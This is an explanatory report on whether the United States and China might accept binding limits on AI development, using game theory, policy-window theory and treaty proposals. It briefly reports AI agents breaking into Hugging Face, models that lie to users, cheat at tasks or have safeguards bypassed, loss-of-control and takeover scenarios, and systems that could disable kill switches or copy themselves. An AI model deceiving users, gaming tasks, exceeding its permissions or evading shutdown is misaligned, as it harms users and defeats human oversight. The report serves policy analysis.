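# Whether rival states will accept binding limits on AI before a dangerous system exists

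## The choice between racing and agreed limits

Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. They could in principle agree to limit that competition, as states have limited some weapons. A binding mutual constraint on AI is a limit on its development that two or more rival states accept together, where each can check whether the others comply and respond if they don't. The alternative is an unconstrained race, in which each state goes as fast as it can because it expects its rivals to do the same. Much of the argument about binding limits is over whether states would accept them before anyone has built a dangerous system, meaning an AI system that could cause a catastrophe or speed up the building of another that could.

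Suppose the leaders of two rival governments receive similar briefings. Their advisers think that within a few years either country could build a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all areas that matter economically or strategically. The advisers are not sure that anyone could control it, or that a country without one could defend itself against a country that had one. Each leader must decide whether to sign a draft agreement under which both sides would stop short of building such a system, admit inspectors to their largest data centres, and be free to resume work if the other side cheats.

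Public statements in the US and China have supported both pursuing powerful AI and guarding against its risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call, at a Politburo study session in April 2025, for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The same paper notes that a national AI safety framework added "prevent loss of control" to its principles that year. These statements do not show what the leaders privately believe.

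To be worth signing, the draft agreement has to be better for each country than the race both would be in if they refused. Under the agreement, each country gives up revenue, scientific results and perhaps a military lead, lets foreigners near its data centres, and still runs some risk that the other side cheats. Those terms look poor by themselves, but refusing them wouldn't remove the danger for either country.

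Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A government that cares most about its own survival would therefore build, accepting a 10 percent risk to everyone. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent, the same government would hold back, even with its priorities unchanged.

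That calculation depends on two percentages that nobody can measure before the system exists. The gains from racing are easier to see. Companies book revenue from each new model, armies can try it out, and economists put figures on what might follow. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that put AI's rewards at as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The losses are forecasts, and experts dispute them. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race would be catastrophically dangerous, decline to say how likely loss of control is. A leader who signs an agreement therefore gives up gains that the finance ministry can count to avoid a loss that some advisers doubt will happen.

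It is difficult to weigh an agreement against a race whose worst outcome nobody has yet seen. This difficulty has no settled name, so this report calls it "the deliberation problem". It makes racing look more attractive for reasons that have little to do with which option is better. That doesn't show that signing is the right choice, because forecasts of disaster can be wrong, and a state could give up a great deal to escape an imaginary danger.

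Waiting for better evidence is risky because the evidence that settles the argument might come only after the point of no return, the moment after which governments could no longer restrain AI development even if they all wanted to. States that deal with each other repeatedly can learn as they go and punish this year's cheating next year. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI is a one-time event, which ends the game they model.

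### Two games

Whether the two leading states can stop racing depends in part on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, each state either restrains itself or races, and the numbers show how each state ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State A's number comes first in each cell.

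In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to race while its rival holds back.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing course alone. Each would get 3 if both restrained, but neither can bring that about alone.

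In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state's first choice is joint restraint and its second is racing alone. The prisoner's dilemma reverses these two choices but is otherwise the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3), but still does better to race if B races (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race, and both states prefer the first. A government might rank the outcomes this way because it thinks that "winning" would probably mean losing control of its own system or provoking an attack from a frightened rival. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma for reasons of this kind. The model of Abraham and colleagues yields either game, depending on whether the shared risk outweighs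 the advantage of arriving first.

In a trust dilemma, a joint race is as stable as joint restraint, since neither state has reason to stop racing alone. Each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will restrain itself. Suppose the ranks are treated as quantities, and let q be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q) to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should restrain when q is above one half. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, a q above one eighth would be enough. This is the logic behind Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, because the worse the race is compared with joint restraint, the less confidence each side needs.

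That argument is correct, but it holds fixed the payoff to a state that restrains alone. If joint restraint is again worth 4 but restraining alone is worth −10 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 92 percent sure that B will restrain before restraint is A's better choice. People who favour racing tend to have this risk in mind, that a state restraining alone will be permanently defeated by whoever cheated. A leader who shares their fear could accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still race.

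### Three conditions for an agreement

People often remark that both sides would rather not race, and wonder why they don't stop. The remark runs together three separate conditions.

The claim that each state privately prefers joint limits can mean two things. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the two states prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but in the prisoner's dilemma that preference alone does not lead to restraint. Only in the trust dilemma does each state also prefer joint restraint to racing alone. A leader who tells colleagues that "we'd both be better off stopping" could mean either.

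Each state must also know that the other has this preference. If both leaders in the example privately conclude that winning would be worse than a joint halt, but each believes the other would race regardless, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it guessed correctly. Public statements are of limited help, since a government that plans to race also has good reason to talk about safety, so that its rival slows down. Abraham and colleagues leave this problem out of their model, which assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. They list private information and differing perceptions among the complications for later work. Yet their practical advice depends on solving the problem. They conclude that aligned incentives will lead to cooperation only if the two countries can share enough information to establish common knowledge,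 and can verify what each has promised. Common knowledge is a demanding standard because each side has to know the facts, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on.

The remaining condition is that both states can commit themselves and verify. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment from verification. A commitment changes the payoffs, because a state that breaks a public pledge loses credibility. If the penalty were heavy enough, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, but they doubt that any realistic pledge would carry a penalty that outweighs a state's concern for its survival. Verification lets one state check that another is keeping an agreement, but it doesn't change the payoffs. It can be enough in a trust dilemma, where neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma both sides would still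 want to cheat, so detection must also bring a penalty. In either game, inspectors have to notice a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by one party, while the other still has time to respond.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal enough to endanger that state.

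### Warning shots and policy windows

Many people who work on AI policy expect the deadlock to be broken by a "warning shot", a dramatic event short of global catastrophe that makes an extreme future risk plain to leaders and the public. It might be a fatal accident, a near miss, or a demonstration that a system can do something frightening. OpenAI used the phrase in August 2026 for the break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). But a company can't make an incident a warning shot by calling it one, because the definition depends on how leaders and the public respond. An incident that alarms specialists but leaves governments unmoved has not worked as a warning shot.

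Such an event could change a leader's private preference by persuading them that racing alone is worse than joint restraint, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the tables into the trust dilemma. It could also add to mutual knowledge, because both leaders would watch it happen in public and each would know the other had seen it. But it does almost nothing for commitment or verification. Governments would still have to write a treaty and train inspectors, and two frightened governments that cannot check on each other may race out of fear.

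It is also uncertain whether a disaster would change states' preferences at all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that disasters short of human extinction will not slow the race to AGI, because they leave its winner-takes-all structure intact. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would harm both players whichever of them caused it, so its size does not affect either player's decision about when to deploy. Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. In their analysis, countries choose before the race has begun, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume that their rival will accelerate. If Tan is right about this, the same incident could support an agreement early on and achieve nothing a few years later. A disaster will also make some leaders want such a system, because the damage shows how powerful it is.

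Suppose, however, that the shock does change minds in both capitals. The best-known account of what happens next comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* asked why governments suddenly act on some problems and ignore others for decades. Kingdon rejected the tidy picture in which officials identify a problem, draw up options and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe the alternative he proposed, in which three "streams" run largely independently of one another:

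- In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to the next, often because of a dramatic event.
- In the policy stream, specialists work up solutions, slowly, and soften them until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable.
- In the politics stream, the national mood shifts and governments change, and with them the willingness to act.

Major change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who do use them policy entrepreneurs. They have usually had a favourite solution for years and been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

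Two details of this account bear on AI. First, the solution generally has to exist before the shock, because attention will have moved on by the time anyone could design one from scratch. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement, a standard that would be hard to meet for an inspection scheme between rival superpowers. Second, a dramatic event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had. On Kingdon's account, years of unheeded warnings and draft treaties could still help, because they establish the worry and develop the solution in advance.

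Kingdon's framework is better at explaining why a shock so often leads nowhere than at predicting when one will lead to an agreement. He built it to explain the US federal government. Scholars have since applied it in dozens of countries, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that many of these studies fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently. They counted 334 applications published between 2014 and 2022. Health, governance and the environment made up 65 percent, and education, economics and energy another 16 percent. Defence and foreign relations were among the subjects in the remaining 19 percent. A treaty between rivals is also harder to achieve than anything Kingdon studied, because the politics have to be favourable in two capitals at once.

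Some analysts, including Katzke and Futerman, think that informed governments can recognise the danger from argument alone and should agree on limits before anyone builds a dangerous system. Others expect rivals to accept binding limits only after a crisis has shown them the harm the race can do, however good the arguments. Still others doubt that such limits are needed yet or would hold. They suggest that a state race to stay ahead, deter its rivals with threats, or wait until the danger is clearer.

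## The case for agreeing before a dangerous system exists

An argument for early limits can start from the case for racing instead of from a forecast that AI will be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman grant the premises of the case for racing without defending them, then argue that anyone who holds those premises should want both sides to stop.

### The premises behind racing

The case for racing to superintelligence rests on two premises. One is that a superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower any state that hadn't built one. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. A country could live with coming second if the advantage were less than decisive, and it would have no rival to race against if other governments didn't know about the advantage.

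Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would be decisive only if progress were very fast near the end. If it were gradual, a rival a few months behind could build its own system and keep rough parity, or see defeat coming and intervene. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody dominates a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a technology with those properties makes a race more likely to end in war, loss of control or upheaval at home.

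A race could lead to war. A US project that is about to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent gives China the same reason to attack it that the United States has to build it. China might limit itself to a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state could avoid being attacked. Its rival might not grasp what a superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Tighter security doesn't help much either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work may have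 only force left.

One argument for early agreement is that if a system can defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. Progress fast enough to make a military advantage decisive would also leave little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still work on a much stronger one. A race shortens that time further, because each side has reason to move researchers from safety to capabilities.

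Even if the United States avoids a war and keeps control of the system, the few people in charge of it would hold the same advantage over American courts, legislators and soldiers that they held over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a small group working fast and in secret would produce a system that democratic institutions could hold to account. Advocates of racing, however, usually say they want to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian superintelligence.

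A leader determined to race could answer some of these objections by trusting the country's engineers and its constitution. The risk of war is harder to dismiss, because the leader is racing to avoid the intolerable prospect of a rival's superintelligence, and the rival can reason the same way. But the argument can persuade only people who accept both premises. Someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains has less reason to fear a pre-emptive strike and still has ordinary commercial and military reasons to hurry. Katzke and Futerman hold that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That distinction may hold for what governments intend, but companies competing for ordinary reasons could still build the dangerous system.

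### Changing the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede less to the advocates of racing. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, which they think is how those advocates see the situation, and revise its payoffs step by step. The table shows one state's payoffs at each stage, and the other state's are symmetrical.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
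|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to a joint race because they count five routes to catastrophe. Advocates of racing tend to concentrate on one, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and hope that technical research on alignment (making AI act as its designers and users intend) will prevent it. But a perfectly obedient AI could still serve a tyrant, provoke a preventive war, disrupt institutions faster than they can adapt, or take over so much work that people gradually lose control of events. Laws, treaties and public debate might reduce those dangers, but they all need time and openness, which a race takes away.

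A state has less to gain from racing alone because arriving first may not let it dominate its rivals. A state with AI at "level 30" might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's model, training their own on its outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider the order of the payoffs and ignore their size. The first revision lowers the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, which leaves the order unchanged, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. This removes the gain from exploiting a restrained rival, but a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The third raises the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5, which turns the game into a trust dilemma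 and would have done so without the other two. The case therefore depends mostly on what cooperation would add, such as joint safety research, common testing rules and an enforceable ban if the risks look too high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not address how likely states are to cooperate on that scale, and they acknowledge that few people have proposed penalties strong enough to enforce such a ban.

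Deterrence here means threatening to sabotage or attack a rival's project, so that racing alone is no longer worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might give states time to reach an agreement, but they are unsure whether states should try it. A government could fire missiles at a rival's data centre after wrongly concluding that the rival was training a forbidden system there. Better algorithms would also reduce the need for large data centres, which are the obvious targets.

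Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that advocates of racing often treat the rival's decision as fixed, when it depends partly on what their own state does. A state that sets out to win a race gives its rival a reason to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI had begun, pointing to modest government investment and to the researchers who still moved between countries. They also quoted that year's US AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative" that America and its allies win.

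### Irreversibility

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology after it has hurt people. This works well enough when people survive the first disaster and can still change course. In a statement supporting the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They argue that the hardest control problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers cannot reliably predict which system will be the first of that kind, so they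 can't plan to stop just short of it. On this view, a government that waits for proof has in effect decided to race, because the first full demonstration of the danger could be the catastrophe itself, and nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

Even without a catastrophe, waiting would make an agreement more intrusive. While no dangerous system exists, governments can concentrate on training, the process that produces a new AI model. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, anybody with a copy could run it, so inspectors would also have to police how people use their chips.

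Even if the irreversibility argument is right, useful evidence could come earlier, from lesser failures such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves expect that the risks could materialise at many stages, some of them long after the first AGI. The argument would also justify banning any technology for which someone can describe an unrecoverable disaster, unless its defenders say how probable the disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators impose strict rules against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The researchers' opinions could be badly wrong in either direction, but no one has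 a better measure yet, and those who would rather wait are also relying on opinion.

### Proposals for an early agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Other countries would have to join, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only the United States and China might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

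The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, completed by early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid repeating that run. People could keep using existing models.

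To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many clusters much smaller than the giant data centres. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

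The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without being monitored. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers if research were not limited, whereas with limits they would have to watch the people with the skills to improve the algorithms, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of them.

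Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Besides the survey, they cite evidence that current models sometimes lie to users or cheat at their tasks, and that people can still bypass their safeguards. This shows that developers can't fully control the systems they have. The case for a decades-long halt depends on how much harder control will become, which is a matter of judgement.

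The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown with a planned end, called Plan A, and presents it as a story. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* places the story's agreement between the United States and China in 2029. The two countries first suspend training while they declare their chips. They then let companies build stronger models under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise at the same pace. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause and set those systems to work on alignment. They restart in 2040 and go on to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project prefers this to an open-ended halt, which it calls Plan S, because it expects any treaty to break down eventually, though it said in an online discussion of the scenario that Plan S "might even be better".

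Plan A would require states to let each other see all AI research, but companies would keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Chips would go into data centres that both sides inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group also calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Nobody has tried to trace chips on that scale, so both figures are forecasts.

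In the least orthodox part of Plan A, which covers what happens if one side walks out, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each would be within the rival's reach, and the owner would destroy the chips before letting the rival seize them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such exposed assets could invite a sudden seizure or a panicked demolition during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, and these data centres could not. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but has almost nothing on how the two governments would decide what to allow. A treaty may not last long if both sides can watch a disputed training run but have no way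 to settle the dispute short of destroying the data centres.

The red lines call asks for much less. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it began on 22 September 2025 with about 200 prominent signatories and later passed 300. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI everywhere, with robust enforcement. The call leaves the choice of red lines to negotiators but offers examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. It argues that agreement is feasible because states have already accepted some of these limits. The United States and China have endorsed the nuclear principle, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have endorsed a ban on AI for mass surveillance. However, those are statements of principle without the enforcement that the call demands.

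The most powerful governments responded poorly. In the same session of the UN General Assembly that opened with the call, the United States and Russia voted against a resolution on military AI, though the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime". A UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the first UN dialogue on AI governance followed on 6 and 7 July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Campaigners, including Global Partners Digital, which published *Drawing the Line* (2026), were still asking for red lines at that meeting. By early December governments had not agreed on any.

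Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, suspect that a treaty is the wrong first step. They use "anticipatory arms control" to mean seeking restraint before armies are using a technology or governments can't easily restrict it. In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers then issued seven principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. Under these principles, states would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and developers would help to anticipate risks. The principles are not binding and do not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A second meeting will follow in April 2027.

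Shaw and colleagues disagree with Katzke and Futerman about what research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe implies for AI. Vaynman and Volpe found that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is used throughout an economy and its armed forces. Shaw and colleagues say AI fits this description exactly. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its size, and that no economy could depend on a system nobody had built. They admit that cheaper or more dispersed training would weaken their point. They don't address a further difficulty, that the largest training runs produce commercial products. The MIRI draft avoids having to distinguish superintelligence projects from commercial ones by banning all large runs, which is one reason it would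 cost so much.

### Leaders with divided beliefs

These arguments concern what informed states should want. Actual leaders may doubt that superintelligence is possible, or believe in its military value and dismiss the danger. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement complains that Plan A seems to assume that, by 2028, politicians will see AI as the AI safety community does. The reader suggests that the whole idea sounds absurd to an ordinary presidential candidate.

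Katzke and Futerman can reply that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it, so disbelief weakens the case for racing as much as the case for restraint. Leaders who accept only half the argument are a harder case. A leader who believes superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but discounts the risk of losing control of it, has to worry about a pre-emptive attack only if the rival believes in the advantage too. If the rival seems sceptical, this leader may expect to race unopposed. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that governments already understand their situation, and they say political will is a bigger obstacle than verification.

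A second answer is that the parties to an agreement need not share a view of the danger. Scher and colleagues note that a government could support a halt because it fears mass unemployment, terrorism or a rival's supremacy, without believing in an AI takeover. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks China might accept Plan A partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the leading country has a motive to refuse. The AI Futures Project also expects the big AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, and its scenario avoids this problem by assuming a wise US government.

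Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt. They suggest starting with modest steps towards transparency and confidence, which sceptics could accept more easily, and having the full text ready in case opinion shifts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* (2026), "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", though he said the audience probably wouldn't listen. The project wants the two powers to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, but even in its best-case scenario, it takes a series of alarming incidents, and not argument alone, to persuade the American government to seek a deal.

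## The case that rivals agree only after a crisis

The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks that real governments, too, are unlikely to agree on limits until events push them into it. His March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, distinguishes "a priori" from "a posteriori" governance. The first means treaties, institutions or conditional commitments that states set up before anyone builds and deploys very powerful AI. The second means agreements that respond to something AI has already done. Leicht calls meaningful agreements in advance "nearly impossible" and wants most people who work on international AI policy to prepare for the second kind.

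### Obstacles to an early agreement

Leicht thinks no large AI power wants a deal that the others could accept, and he complains that people who design AI treaties tend to assume such a deal exists and only has to be found. The United States can regulate its own companies through state or federal law, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It might want factories, military bases or intelligence from them, but it doesn't want them to regulate AI more. A Chinese initiative without American support would fail, because any country that joined would risk its access to American chips and models. Smaller powers know and care less about AI than the United States and China, which they would like to constrain and which may suspect them of trying to catch up.

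Both great powers would also have to let outsiders near model weights and training methods that they have begun to guard closely. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but he doubts that this will reassure such suspicious governments.

This argument has a large gap, because Leicht says he is no expert on China and leaves out its internal incentives. The claim about the United States also holds only while Washington isn't afraid of what a Chinese company might build, since no American law can stop that company from losing control of a superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government does want restraint from China on AI, and would give up its own project to get it. Whether the great powers gain from a deal therefore depends on what they believe about the danger.

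Leicht thinks governments believe very different things about AI. His evidence is the US "diffusion framework", a plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited imports of the best AI chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht argues that foreign ministries would have bargained, threatened and demanded top-level meetings if they had understood what those chips were worth. He saw so little of this that he concluded most diplomats were unaware of what was happening in AI.

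Even if every government could be brought to the same view of AI today, Leicht expects their views to change before diplomats could finish a treaty. Each time a government "wakes up" to AI, it sees new risks and benefits and reconsiders what it had conceded. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer markets. As AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers. The new negotiators had little reason to trust compromises that others had reached with different priorities, and the law nearly failed. A treaty process would go worse if it began with deepfakes and copyright and ended with military advantage.

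This is the most original part of Leicht's case, because it would apply even to a perfectly designed treaty. But the EU did finish its AI law in 2024. An agreement reached after a crisis would face the same difficulty, since the next surprise could reopen it too. Leicht gives good reasons to expect early agreements to be unstable, but a government that starts to take AI more seriously may want a stricter agreement than the one being negotiated.

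### Narrow agreements in a hurry

Leicht expects many small agreements, each about one urgent problem, rather than a comprehensive treaty. States might act together after terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, or after mass unemployment drove people across borders. They might try to keep a superintelligence from rogue actors once somebody had built one. Or they might tire of paying for an arms race, as Britain had when the naval powers agreed to limits in 1922. He pictures last-minute summits where heads of government make the important decisions themselves, with hastily assembled advisers. Many issues would never come up, because no crisis would force them onto the agenda.

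Leicht's preferred model is the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one risk from one country, and the United States, China and Russia all supported it. Although the agreement was meant to stop Iran from getting a weapon it did not have, Leicht counts it as reactive because the world had known for decades what nuclear weapons could do.

On that definition, a reactive agreement doesn't require a disaster. It could follow the misuse of weaker AI systems, or ruinous spending on data centres, and still come before anyone had built a dangerous system. Leicht's other route, a deal to stop superintelligence from spreading, would come only after such a system existed. People who cite him to show that states must suffer a catastrophe first are claiming more than he does.

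He asks for two kinds of preparation. Countries that might host or broker talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar, Germany and India, need to understand AI before they are asked to do so. Policy specialists should also have short proposals "in the drawer" that are written in the language of the officials who would use them. Leaders should be able to adopt one part of a proposal without accepting the rest.

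### Preparing for a crisis

A year later, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They call the deadlock structural because it comes from who controls AI and what those actors want, so better summits or clearer principles won't end it. Their account of American and Chinese incentives is close to Leicht's, but they say more about companies and institutions. Industry analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators mostly depend on developers to tell them what a model can do. UN bodies work by consensus and tend to settle for what the most reluctant member will accept. Trust in scientists and the media has also fallen, which makes it harder for governments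 to agree on the facts.

In ordinary times, many people can block an agreement with little harm to themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a highly visible disaster makes inaction damaging. Leaders have to decide in days, authority passes temporarily to a few officials or technical experts, and they can bypass opponents who would normally have a veto. The opportunity is brief, as in Kingdon's account.

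They support this with interviews and three case studies: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. They conclude that lasting rules are most likely when nobody can deny what went wrong, the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and an institution already exists to coordinate the response. The pandemic met few of these conditions.

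Because all three cases are crises, comparing them can suggest which crises lead to agreements, but not whether states need a crisis to agree. The conditions are also hard to meet. An AI failure that froze banks everywhere might meet them, and would probably lead to rules about AI in banking. If one country's laboratory lost control of a model, the harm might be uneven and the cause disputed, and there would be no equivalent of the central banks to take charge.

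Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now. The drafters would set the scope and main obligations and divide the text into modules that governments could combine to suit the emergency. Crossing a pre-agreed red line, for instance in the design of biological weapons, would trigger duties such as reporting the threat. Existing bodies would handle as much of the enforcement as possible.

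Wilkinson and colleagues cite as a precedent a US-led draft for phasing down a group of refrigerant chemicals. The draft was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. This supports preparing texts in advance, but it gives little support to the claim that states need a crisis before they agree. By Wilkinson and colleagues' account, the draft had to wait for political alignment, and they mention no disaster that produced that alignment.

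A prepared text also leaves the hardest work undone. Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments bring the treaty into force. These are the questions that now prevent the United States and China from reaching an agreement. The two governments would save time on the wording, but they would have only a few days, in the middle of a crisis, to settle how inspections would work.

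The rest of the plan depends less on rivals. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get more money and a formal role in emergencies. They would also supply experts for cross-border response teams. Governments would draft emergency powers in advance, such as the power to demand a company's data or temporarily restrict a system. These powers would remain subject to courts and legislatures. Leaders would have back-channels modelled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

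Developers would also build shutdown tools. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when it begins to produce certain dangerous outputs, and a kill switch stops or pauses the whole system. These could contain many accidents, but they would not stop a system that can disable them or has copied itself elsewhere.

### Three claims about early agreement

These works can leave the impression that rivals cannot agree in advance. A weaker claim is that early agreement is unlikely, and a separate, practical claim is that people who want limits on AI should put their effort into preparing for a crisis. Someone could think early agreement unlikely and still work for it, because a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth more than a good chance of responding well to one.

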